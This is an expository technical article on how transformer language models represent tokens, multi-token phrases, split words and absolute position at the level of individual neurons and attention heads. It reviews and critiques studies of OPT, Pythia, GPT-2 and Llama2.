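These neurons lower the scores of candidates for the next token, and they are active when those candidates are likely. A neuron that lowers the scores of years activates far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many neurons raising and lowering the same tokens' scores combine into a better-calibrated estimate. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* describes how this could help by making the model more confident in its first choice, when the neurons lower the alternatives, or less confident, when they lower the first choice itself.

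| | Token detectors in OPT | Late suppression neurons in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | first half of the network | mostly the last few layers |
| Active when | a particular token is the input | a set of tokens is plausible as the next one |
| Tokens lowered | usually the input itself | candidates for the next token |
| Other effect | raises likely next tokens | little effect on other tokens |

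The method that finds late suppression neurons would probably miss many of OPT's detectors. It selects neurons with a few strongly negative projections and no equally strong positive ones, whereas the "weather" detector's projections range from −0.08 to 0.11.

Lowering a token's score is also different from depletion, in which a neuron removes a direction it has read. Gerstner and Schütze sorted OLMo-7B's neurons by both criteria and found 410 that lower the scores of a specific set of tokens. Only one of these was in a depletion class, compared with 274 of the 1,319 neurons that raise the scores of a set of tokens. The researchers caution that their method for telling raising from lowering is not very reliable for gated neurons, because the same neuron can do either, depending on the sign of its value.

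## How early layers handle phrases and split words

Many phrases and rare names take up more than one token. A feed-forward neuron can recognise one only at its last token, after attention has brought information about the earlier tokens there. From then on, detection is simple arithmetic. Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. A neuron with the value

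ReLU(x + y − 1)

is active only when both tokens are present.

It is less clear how many neurons a model uses for each phrase. Some neurons in OPT appear to respond to only a few phrases each, but work on other models suggests that phrases mostly share neurons.

### Bigrams and trigrams in OPT

Voita and colleagues extended their analysis of single tokens to sequences of two tokens (bigrams) and three tokens (trigrams). When a neuron was active at some position, they counted the bigram and trigram ending there as triggers. For each alive neuron in the first half of the network, they then counted how many different bigrams, and how many different trigrams, were needed to cover 95% of its activations. Both numbers were smaller in larger models, as with single tokens.

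The search for n-gram detectors covered only trigrams. The test uses the same three steps and 95% thresholds as the one for token detectors, but applies them to trigrams. The first step keeps a neuron if up to 50 trigrams, instead of up to five tokens, account for at least 95% of its activations.

Larger models have more trigram detectors, and the number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models can represent wider families of features. The gap between large and small models is also wider for trigrams than for single tokens. The paper shows these counts only as curves.

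In each layer, most of the covered trigrams are new, meaning that no lower layer has a detector for them. As with single tokens, chance alone could produce this. If the sample contained 2 million different trigrams and each layer covered 10,000 of them at random, about 95% of the trigrams covered by the eleventh layer would be new.

### What the trigram test lets through

The test can't distinguish a neuron that detects a three-token phrase from one that detects a rare token. Suppose a neuron detects an unusual surname that occurs 40 times in the 5 million tokens, each time after a different pair of tokens. The neuron is active on every occurrence of 40 different trigrams, so it passes all three steps, even though the first two tokens of each trigram don't affect it. Voita and colleagues don't describe a step that removes such neurons from the count of trigram detectors.

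Many tokens in the vocabulary are probably this rare. Under Zipf's law, where a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, only about 8,800 of OPT's 50,272 tokens would occur at least 50 times in a sample of 5 million tokens. This estimate is rough because the sample mixes prose with code and mathematics. But more than 10,000 tokens have a detector in the 66B model, so at least some detectors probably respond to tokens rare enough to cause the problem.

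The test is also lenient towards neurons that rarely activate. A neuron that is active 52 times or fewer in the sample passes step 1 automatically, because 50 trigrams always account for at least 95% of its activations. A trigram that occurs only once in the sample and activates the neuron also counts as covered. A neuron that is active 30 times, on 30 unrelated trigrams that each occur once, therefore passes as a trigram detector.

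Real phrase detectors can fail the test, however, if their phrase is common. A neuron for "social security" would be active on "the social security", "of social security", "for social security" and many other trigrams. If the phrase follows 90 different words in the sample, 50 trigrams may well not be enough.

| Made-up neuron | Token test | Trigram test |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the common token " title" | passes | fails |
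| Detects a surname that occurs 40 times | passes | passes |
| Detects "social security" after any word | fails | probably fails |
| Detects "as well as" | fails | passes |
| Active 30 times, on unrelated trigrams that occur once | fails | passes |

These errors could account for part of the growth with model size. Alive neurons in larger OPT models activate less often on average, so more of them probably fall below 52 activations. The jump at 30B may still reflect a real change, but the published counts aren't enough to determine how much of the jump is real.

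Both kinds of false detector would be easy to remove. One could reclassify a trigram detector as a token detector if it is active on nearly all other occurrences of its final tokens. One could also list a neuron's trigrams in half of the sample and test in the other half whether they still activate it, which would exclude trigrams that occur only once.

### Detokenization

Voita and colleagues' work on trigram detectors is part of a longer line of research on how models recombine split words. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained models with softmax linear units, an activation function designed to make more neurons interpretable. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), they found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Elhage and colleagues introduced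 the term "de-tokenization" for the way early layers map such pieces, and compound words, to a single representation of their meaning.

Whether a word is split often depends on trivial details. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. They group fixed phrases such as "social security" with split words, because the two words mean something different together than apart. On this view, early layers translate the tokenizer's vocabulary into a much larger one that includes all the common phrases.

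If a model fails to join the pieces of a split word, it can process the word incorrectly. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gave Llama2-7B the word "advanced" split in two different ways. After " ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as it did after the whole word, including "technology". After " advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

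A split word's representation forms at the position of its last piece. Busigin and Pinter cite a 2025 study by Guy Kaplan and colleagues, who could decode the whole word from that position in the early to middle layers. They also cite a 2024 report by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that, in early layers, the last position of such words loses information about the preceding tokens. This resembles how OPT's token detectors suppress their triggers, except that the lost information is about tokens at earlier positions.

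### Phrases that share neurons

In a 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues looked in Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, for the neurons that do this joining. They chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", and left out pairs in which one word strongly predicts the other. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short texts ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else.

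They then trained probes on the neuron values at the last token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal values. Their probes could use only a fixed number of neurons, and when the limit was one, the probe used the neuron that best separated the phrase from its near misses.

Many single neurons separated their phrase almost perfectly, but on a much wider sample of text they were also active on many unrelated n-grams, so they were not dedicated detectors. One neuron in the second layer of the 70M model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe", so looking only at the strongest examples would miss most of what activates it.

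A combination of such neurons can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that were active on "social security" and mostly inactive on pairs containing only one of the words. Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations nearly perfectly separated "social security" from every other two-token sequence the researchers observed. They found similar neurons for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of the 1B model.

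### Why one phrase at a time makes sharing work

Suppose a layer has six neurons and each phrase activates its own set of three. The layer could detect 20 phrases, because six neurons form 20 different sets of three, compared with six phrases if each had a single neuron. If "social security" activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, any other phrase activates at most two of them. When active neurons have value 1 and inactive ones 0, the sum of these three values reaches 3 only for "social security".

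| At this position | Active neurons | Sum of neurons 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| "credit card" | 3, 5, 6 | 1 |
| "prime factors" and "credit card" at once | all six | 3 |

In the last row, two other phrases together would look exactly like "social security", but they cannot occur together because only one bigram ends at any position. The same is true of n-grams of any given length, which makes them unusually well suited to sharing neurons. The gain grows quickly with the size of the layer, since 100 neurons form 161,700 sets of three.

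Many other features can occur together. A text can be in French and about football, for example, so features for the two would interfere if they shared neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this as a reason why they found neurons that seem dedicated to one context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Phrase features can sometimes interfere too, because a bigram and the trigram that contains it end at the same position, and attention may have brought in information about phrases from earlier in the text.

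Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of sharing in the weights. Their argument starts from an idealised case, in which n phrases share two dimensions of the stream. Place the phrases at equal distances round a circle of radius α, and give each one a ReLU unit whose input weights point towards it. The unit for the current phrase receives α², and its neighbours receive α²·cos(2π/n). To silence the neighbours and leave a value of 1 for the right unit, the bias b and the radius must satisfy

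b = −α²·cos(2π/n) and α²·(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

| Phrases in two dimensions | α² | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 50 | 127 | −126 |

As more phrases share the space, the weights must be larger and the bias more negative. Gurnee and colleagues found that the product of weight length and bias was much more negative in the early layers of every Pythia model, as this argument predicts. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers relies much more on sharing than the rest.

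This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers point out that the idealised case has one neuron per phrase, so it describes phrases that share the residual stream but not neurons. A neuron dedicated to one rare phrase would also need large weights and a negative bias, because it has to stay silent on almost everything else. The weights are therefore consistent with both dedicated and shared neurons.

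Gurnee and colleagues switched off some of the neurons that respond to whole contexts and measured the effect on predictions, but they report no such test for the phrase neurons they found by probing. The sum of three neurons may therefore identify "social security" without any later layer using it. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that separating a phrase from its near misses is an easy task, so the model could really use far more than three neurons for a phrase. To check that neurons were a sensible unit to study, they compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive directions after a random change of axes, and the neurons were better.

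Handling phrases also took about as many neurons in the 6.9B Pythia model as in the 70M one, whereas larger OPT models have more trigram detectors. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the number of detectors in OPT jumps at 30B parameters, and every Pythia model is smaller than that.

### How attention finds the other piece

Before a neuron can combine "sap" and "iens", attention has to bring information about "sap" to the position of "iens". Kamoda and colleagues showed that much of this ability is visible in the first-layer attention weights of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). They used text mainly to check their results.

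An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 in this model. For the current position i and each position j up to and including it, a head computes a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Leaving out a constant that has no effect, the score is

score(i, j) = x_i·W·x_j + b·x_j

where W and b are fixed after training. In the first layer, x is the token's embedding plus the position's vector, divided by a scale that normalization sets. Multiplying out the sums gives six terms, which Kamoda and colleagues analysed separately.

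| Term depends on | What they found |
|---|---|
| Both tokens | in some heads, high for tokens that often occur together |
| Both positions | wave-shaped, with high values for nearby positions |
| The earlier position only | rises steadily, which favours recent positions |
| The earlier token only | in several heads, higher for rarer tokens |
| One token and one position (two terms) | small contribution |

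The first of these terms accounts for much of the matching. The researchers fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by this term. In head 7 (counting from zero), " sap" came first and "Al" second, which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top five included " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

To test this over the whole vocabulary, they compared the rankings with how often each pair of tokens occurs in a large collection of web text. They measured the match with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 scored 0.88 on average, head 11 0.81 and head 6 0.79, while the lowest head scored 0.29. Some heads follow other patterns, such as head 1, which gives its highest scores to tokens identical to the current one.

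The two purely positional terms add a preference for nearby tokens. Combined with the other terms, they favour a token that is both close and a likely partner, which is what joining the pieces of a word requires. On real text, at position 500, head 7 attended most to the nearest tokens, as expected from the weights.

The AUROC scores don't isolate split words, because frequent pairs also include ordinary neighbours such as "of the". The analysis stops before the feed-forward layer, so it doesn't show how the model uses the information. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that single-token words need no joining, so something should switch off the preference for nearby tokens in those cases. They leave open how this works.

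### What the feed-forward layer adds

Busigin and Pinter ran an experiment to separate the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer. They took English words that a model's tokenizer keeps as single tokens and split them into pieces. They then measured canonicity, the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and at the whole-word token, in the second-to-last layer. In Llama2-7B, splits in the top fifth by canonicity led to the same most likely next token as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth.

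They then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece. In about 6,400 pairs, the second piece was the same, as in "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). The input at the last position is identical in both words, so any difference must come from what attention brings from earlier positions. In about 6,250 other pairs, the first piece was the same, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention reads from the same first piece in both words, so most of the difference should arise in the feed-forward layer.

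For each pair, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and let the rest of the model run. If the run on "error" then produced a representation close to that of "poor", the component carried the relevant information. They report how much of the gap between the two runs each copy closed.

When the second piece was shared, copying the attention output of Layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. Layer numbers start at zero, so Layer 1 is the second block. No copy before that layer had any effect, and later attention layers added little. When the first piece was shared, copying the attention output of Layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, but copying its feed-forward output closed 53%. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together.

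Attention's signal is weak. Three heads carried most of it and together closed 39% of the gap. Their output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. The signal also depends on what the first piece is. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention writes a weak signal towards the whole word, which the feed-forward layer combines with the last piece.

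Attention also carries information between ordinary neighbouring words, so they ran the same test on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both kinds of pair, the copy closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split ones. The attention copy also raised the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token matched that of the source word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

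Busigin and Pinter also tested how the feed-forward layer contributes by multiplying its Layer 1 output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then fell. They argue that the lack of a threshold rules out the kind of discrete look-up that the key-value account describes.

This experiment doesn't count against dedicated phrase neurons. Halving a layer's output halves the contribution of every neuron in it, so even a single dedicated detector would fade smoothly. Scaling the layer's input would be a better test, because a look-up should then switch on at some threshold.

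### How many layers it takes

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, from eight families, but the number of layers varied. They report 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 for models with a learned vector for each position, such as OPT. Rotary encoding builds the distance between two tokens into the attention score. Another scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. The table gives the first layer at which the stream at the last piece carries enough information to close 80% of the gap.

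| Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (6 models) | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM-7B1) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions (5 models) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |
| of which OPT-1.3B (24 layers) | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| of which OPT-6.7B (32 layers) | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Words split into more pieces take more layers, but later pieces add fewer. In Llama2-7B, going from two pieces to three adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one. Positions in the middle of a word pass information along. In five-piece words, replacing the stream at all the middle positions with the stream from a failed run lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 21%.

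Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with rotary encoding can find the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions first has to compute which token is adjacent. They have not tested this, and Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate it because GPT-2, which has learned positions, already favours nearby tokens in its first layer. That preference may not be precise enough to pick out the previous token, however. The comparison also rests on few models, no two of which differ only in position encoding. The closest pair is probably GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share a training corpus and a tokenizer. GPT-J-6B, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at Layer 1, and GPT-Neo-1.3B reached it at Layer 5.

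Both OPT models take about the first third of their layers to join two pieces, and Voita and colleagues found most of the dead neurons and n-gram detectors in those layers. This fits the idea that these layers mainly handle words and short phrases.

The outcome can already be predicted at this depth. Busigin and Pinter used the difference between the average streams for successful and failed splits as a direction for scoring new cases. In Llama2-7B at Layer 2, the score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the top and bottom fifths and dropped the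 harder cases in between.

These findings cover only words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole. Joining tokens matters most for rare names and technical terms, but these have no single-token version to compare with, so it is unclear whether models handle them the same way.

### Dedicated and shared neurons in the same layer

A layer could easily contain both neurons dedicated to one phrase and neurons that represent phrases in combination. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on toy models in which the most common and important features get their own dimensions and the many rarer ones share the rest. If language models do the same, the most useful phrases would have dedicated neurons, and most other phrases would be represented by combinations of neurons.

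The OPT and Pythia methods would each find only part of this. A neuron that responds to hundreds of unrelated phrases fails the trigram test at step 1, so Voita and colleagues would not have counted it, even if it was useful. The Pythia probes covered only 21 phrases, so they would have missed a dedicated detector for any other phrase. The models also differ, because Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and are rarely exactly zero.

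OPT's dead neurons are harder to reconcile with sharing. Phrases need to share neurons when a layer has more phrases to detect than neurons, yet OPT's early layers leave many neurons unused. If the dead neurons are stuck and can't take on new phrases, phrases would have to share the live ones anyway. No one seems to have run the Pythia probes on OPT, so it is unknown whether its phrases share neurons.

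None of the experiments measures how much either kind of neuron contributes to the joining. Voita and colleagues did not switch off any trigram detectors to measure the effect. Gurnee and colleagues showed that three shared neurons are enough to identify a phrase, but not that the model relies on them. The strongest causal evidence, the 53% figure for the feed-forward layer, applies to thousands of neurons at once.

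The two OPT models in Busigin and Pinter's study belong to the family that Voita and colleagues analysed, so one could combine their methods. An experiment on OPT-6.7B could copy the values of only the trigram detectors from a successful split into a failed one, then do the same with an equal number of other active neurons, and compare how much of the gap each copy closes. Many split words will have no dedicated detector, so if the model still joins them, combinations of neurons must be responsible.

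## Positional neurons: how they are found, what they encode and how they arise

Positional neurons respond mainly to the current token's position in the text, rather than to particular words. Voita and colleagues first noticed neurons that were active only at the first few positions. They then searched every OPT model for neurons whose activity depends on position, and trained small models from scratch to find out how these neurons arise.

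### Scoring a neuron's dependence on position

The search uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are the position of a token and whether the neuron is active there. The researchers ran full-length texts of T = 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics and CodeParrot through each model, so every position occurred equally often. Write f_p for the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f for its activation frequency over all positions. The score is

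I = (1/T) · Σ [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

where the sum runs over all positions from 1 to T. The score is zero if the neuron is active equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if it scores above 0.05. They do not state the base of the logarithm, so the examples here use natural logarithms.

If a neuron is active at the first 1,024 positions of every text and never afterwards, then f is 0.5, each f_p is 1 or 0, and every position contributes ln 2. The score is ln 2, about 0.69, the highest possible. Any other fixed set of 1,024 positions would give the same score, because the formula ignores the order of the positions.

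Suppose instead that the neuron is active only at the first 17 positions, again in every text. Each of those positions contributes ln(2048/17), or 4.79, and each of the other 2,031 contributes ln(2048/2031), or 0.0083. The average is 0.048, so the neuron fails the test, although its activity depends only on position. With 18 positions, it would score 0.0504 and pass. (In base 2, every score would be 1.44 times as large, and 12 positions would be enough.) The test can therefore miss the kind of neuron that prompted the search.

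| Made-up neuron | Activation frequency | Score | Highest score possible at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at exactly half of the positions | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Active at the first 17 positions only | 0.8% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Active on 70% of tokens in the first half of a text and 30% in the second | 50% | 0.082 | 0.69 |
| Active on 20% of tokens at every position | 20% | 0 | 0.50 |

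The neuron in the third row passes the 0.05 threshold, although position accounts for only 12% of the uncertainty about its activity and the text accounts for the rest. A score above 0.05 therefore means that position matters, but only a high score means that it matters more than the text.

The last column also shows that a neuron's activation frequency limits its score. A neuron that is active on fewer than about 0.87% of tokens can't reach 0.05, whatever its pattern. This could distort comparisons between models, because the alive neurons in the early layers of large OPT models are rarely active, and some may miss the 0.05 threshold even though they depend entirely on position.

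Dividing each score by its highest possible value would remove this limit but create false positives. A neuron that activates a hundred times in the whole sample can do so at no more than a hundred positions, so it would look partly positional by chance. The fixed threshold of 0.05 avoids this problem because a neuron unaffected by position has an expected score of about 1/(2M) for M texts, or 0.001 for 500 texts.

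A neuron can also appear positional because it responds to content that tends to occur at certain positions. Code files often start with import statements, for example, so a neuron that responds to them might be active mostly near the beginning. This does not explain the clearest positional neurons, whose patterns are the same in encyclopedia articles, mathematics questions and code.

### Four patterns

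Voita and colleagues sort positional neurons by how their activation frequency changes across the 2,048 positions.

| Type | Activation frequency across positions | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | switches repeatedly between low and high ranges | exactly 0 or 1 within the ranges | close to 0 or 1 |
| Both extremes | has ranges at 0 and ranges at 1 but does not oscillate; most often active only before or only after some position | exactly 0 and 1 | close to 0 and 1 |
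| One extreme | has ranges at 0 or ranges at 1, but not both | exactly 0 or 1 | close to 0 or 1 |
| Other | varies with position but never stays at 0 or 1 | smooth, so the frequency at one position predicts the next | noisy |

At most positions, one could predict from the position alone whether a strong oscillatory neuron or a strong neuron with both extremes is active. A neuron with one extreme is this predictable only in part of the text. For example, it might be inactive in every text before position 500 and respond to particular words after that.

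The difference between strong and weak patterns follows from how a neuron computes its value. In the first block, leaving normalization and attention aside, the neuron's sum at position p is

w·e(t) + w·v(p) + b

where e(t) is the embedding of the current token and v(p) is the learned vector for the position. If the position term swings between −10 and 10 while the token term stays between −1 and 1, the word can change the outcome only near a crossing point, where the position term and the bias almost cancel. The neuron then has a strong pattern. If the two terms are about equally large, the word matters at most positions.

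### Ten neurons that cover the whole text

The second layer of the 125M model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. Their active ranges look alike but are shifted along the text, regularly enough that together they cover all 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues find that none of the ten is redundant.

As a small example of how shifted ranges encode a position, suppose that three neurons repeat the same pattern every 12 positions, each shifted relative to the others and active for six positions in a row.

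| Positions | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | on | off | off |
| 3–4 | on | on | off |
| 5–6 | on | on | on |
| 7–8 | off | on | on |
| 9–10 | off | off | on |
| 11–12 | off | off | off |

The three neurons produce six combinations, so together they narrow the position down to two places in the cycle, whereas any one of them narrows it down only to six. Without neuron B, positions 1 to 4 would look the same, and so would positions 7 to 10. The pattern starts again at position 13. A fourth neuron that is active only after position 12 would tell the two cycles apart, and neurons with both extremes could do this in OPT. Voita and colleagues conclude that the two types together let small models determine absolute position rather accurately.

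The neurons' on/off states can indicate position only approximately. Each neuron switches on once and off once per cycle, so ten neurons divide a cycle into at most 20 ranges. Even ten neurons with no regular pattern could produce only 1,024 on/off combinations, half the number of positions. The neurons' activation values could carry more precise information, but the study did not record them.

The regular shifts could come from the position vectors themselves. As the previous section described, the attention scores that Kamoda and colleagues computed from GPT-2's learned position vectors were wave-shaped. If OPT's vectors also trace a wave along the text, a neuron that responds to the wave is active on every crest, and a neuron that responds to the same wave with a delay has the same active ranges, shifted. This explanation does not require the ten neurons to coordinate, only to respond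 at different phases. Training would still have to spread the phases evenly, which it might do because a second neuron with the same phase would add little.

### Changes with size and depth

Oscillatory neurons are the most common type of positional neuron in OPT models smaller than 6.7B. Larger models have none, and their positional neurons have one or both extremes. From 13B to 66B, neurons with both extremes disappear and those with one extreme become more common. Voita and colleagues plot each neuron as a circle at its layer but give no totals.

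They take this as a hint that large models depend less on absolute position and more on "something more meaningful". The trend in the neurons is clear, but it is weaker evidence of how much the models depend on position. Every OPT model adds a position vector to the residual stream, where attention can use it directly. A stream 9,216 numbers wide could retain position even if no neuron marked ranges of positions. To test this, one could train a classifier to predict position from the stream at each layer and compare the models.

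The number of positional neurons also rises and falls twice over the depth of the network, once in roughly the first third and once in the rest. In the 1.3B and 2.7B models, neurons with both extremes dominate the first stage and oscillatory neurons dominate the second. In the 13B and 30B models, neurons with both extremes matter less in the second stage, and the patterns there are weaker.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers use position locally, to detect shallow patterns, and later layers use it more globally, to handle longer contexts. Their main evidence is that the first stage coincides with the sparse layers, where the dead neurons and n-gram detectors are. The mechanism is doubtful. To recognise "social security", a model has to establish that the two words are next to each other. A neuron that is active from position 300 to 500 does not indicate this, because both words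 usually fall in the same range. Position vectors could help attention find the previous token, but range neurons probably could not. One could test the idea by setting the first-stage positional neurons to their average values and checking whether the model still joins split words.

### Position without position vectors

A model can learn positional information without a position encoding. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained without position encodings to models that use learned vectors, fixed sine and cosine vectors, or ALiBi, which penalizes attention to distant tokens. The comparison uses perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

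| Model size | No encoding | Learned vectors | Sine and cosine | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350M | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760M | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3B | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

Leaving out the positional encoding made almost no difference compared with using learned position vectors, as OPT does. To see whether the models had recovered the missing information, the researchers trained a small network on each layer's output to predict the token's position, from 0 to 1,023. For the model without positional encoding, predictions from the first layer were no better than chance, but position became readable within four layers. By the middle layers, predictions were about as accurate as for the model with learned vectors. They became less precise further into a text.

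The researchers also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, which raised the average loss at that token from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses its positional information. The result shows that the model is sensitive to word order, but a model could track which words are close together without using absolute positions.

Their explanation is that causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, lets a model estimate how many tokens came before. To support this, they ran a control experiment with masked language models, which fill in missing words and attend in both directions, so every token can attend to the same number of tokens. Perplexity was 147 without position encoding and about 4 with each of the three encodings.

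Attention can count in a simple way. Suppose that the first token of every text carries a marker of size 1 that no other token has, and that an attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens it can see. At position i, the head copies 1/i of the marker. A neuron with the value

ReLU(100/i − 1)

is then active only before position 100, and one with the value ReLU(1 − 100/i) only after it. These are neurons with both extremes. The marker also shows why position becomes harder to read further on. Between positions 10 and 11 the copied amount changes by 0.009, but between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it changes by only 0.000001.

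*StableMask* (2024) proves a version of this for slightly altered causal attention. It constructs weights with which one attention layer and one feed-forward layer compute every token's absolute position, using one head and two coordinates of the residual stream. The proof adapts one by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues for models without position encoding. Their construction needs three coordinates. These proofs show that a transformer can compute position this way, but not that training leads it to do so.

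### What averaging leaves behind

A model may not need a marker. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found positional information in a model with random weights that received random vectors as input. When the weights are small, an untrained head attends almost equally to every token it can see, so its output at position m is close to an average of m vectors. Averaging unrelated vectors makes their differences cancel, and the variance of the output's coordinates shrinks in proportion to 1/m:

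variance = d²σ⁴ / m

Here d is the width of the stream and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance is 0.094 at the first position and 0.0002 at the 512th.

This signal survives layer normalization, which rescales every vector to the same spread, because the stream also contains the token's own embedding, which does not shrink with position. Normalization keeps the proportions of the two parts, and these still depend on m.

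The same shrinkage appeared in the lowest layer of a fully trained model, but higher layers deviated from it. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) argue in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that variance alone is too weak a signal after training, and they point to another effect of averaging. If attention is uniform and the input vectors are unrelated, the outputs at positions m and n, with m < n, have a cosine similarity of √(m/n). The similarity is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20, so nearby positions have more similar vectors.

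To test this, they trained six-layer models without position encoding on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. For each token, they took pairs of earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one had the vector more similar to the token's own, which would happen half the time by chance. In the trained reversal model, the share was 58% for the token embeddings, 91% after the first layer, 99% after the third and 83% after the last. Vector lengths, which the variance account relies on, kept their order much less well after training. Most inputs were 22 tokens or shorter, however, and it is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary text.

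Both accounts concern attention, and Chi and colleagues leave the feed-forward layer out of their analysis. Voita and colleagues suggested that models without position encoding encode position through positional neurons, and they list an explanation of how these models do it among the main results in the published version of their paper. However, feed-forward neurons cannot count tokens themselves. They can take a gradually changing quantity that attention has written, such as 1/i, and turn it into a sharp distinction between positions before and after some point.

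### Training with and without position vectors

To test their suggestion, Voita and colleagues trained two 125M-parameter models with the usual OPT set-up, one with position vectors and one without. They trained both for 300,000 batches on OpenWebText, a 3-billion-token open copy of GPT-2's training data. The model without position vectors also developed many strong positional neurons, but none were oscillatory. Most of its clear patterns were broader, such as a neuron that is active only after some position.

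The counting mechanism would produce this result. A quantity such as 1/i only falls as the text goes on, so a neuron that takes it as input crosses its threshold at most once and can separate early positions from late ones. To oscillate, a neuron needs an input that goes up and down. Learned position vectors could supply one from the first layer. A model without them could build one by combining many neurons with different thresholds, but this takes more layers and seems to bring little benefit.

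Even with position vectors, the standard model developed oscillatory neurons late. It had strong positional patterns after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches, but oscillatory neurons only at 300,000. The researchers conclude that learning absolute position takes longer. One possible reason is that the vectors start out random. A neuron can have clean ranges hundreds of positions long only if neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and training has to create that similarity. Measuring how similar neighbouring vectors were at each of the three stages would test this.

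OPT models have both possible sources of positional information, learned position vectors and causal attention, and the study does not separate them. An experiment on the largest GPT-2 model suggests a way to do so. Like many language models, this one has an attention sink at the first position, meaning that later positions give it a large share of their attention whatever the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that swapping the first position's vector with another position's vector moved the sink to that other position. The same swap in OPT would show which positional neurons follow the vector and which depend on the number of preceding tokens.

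Attention heads can also write position into the stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that a group of heads in GPT-2 writes a tag from which a linear model can explain about 67% of the variance in absolute position. Three of these heads attend most to the marker at the start of the text. The marker contributes the same vector everywhere, but how much of it the heads copy depends on the current position. This resembles the marker example above, except that GPT-2 has learned position vectors for the heads to read.

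### Position in rotary models

Most recent models use rotary encoding, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. They should therefore resemble the 125M model without position vectors and have some neurons that distinguish the start of a text from the rest, but no oscillatory ones. The available studies test this prediction only in part, because they examine attention and whole layers rather than individual neurons.

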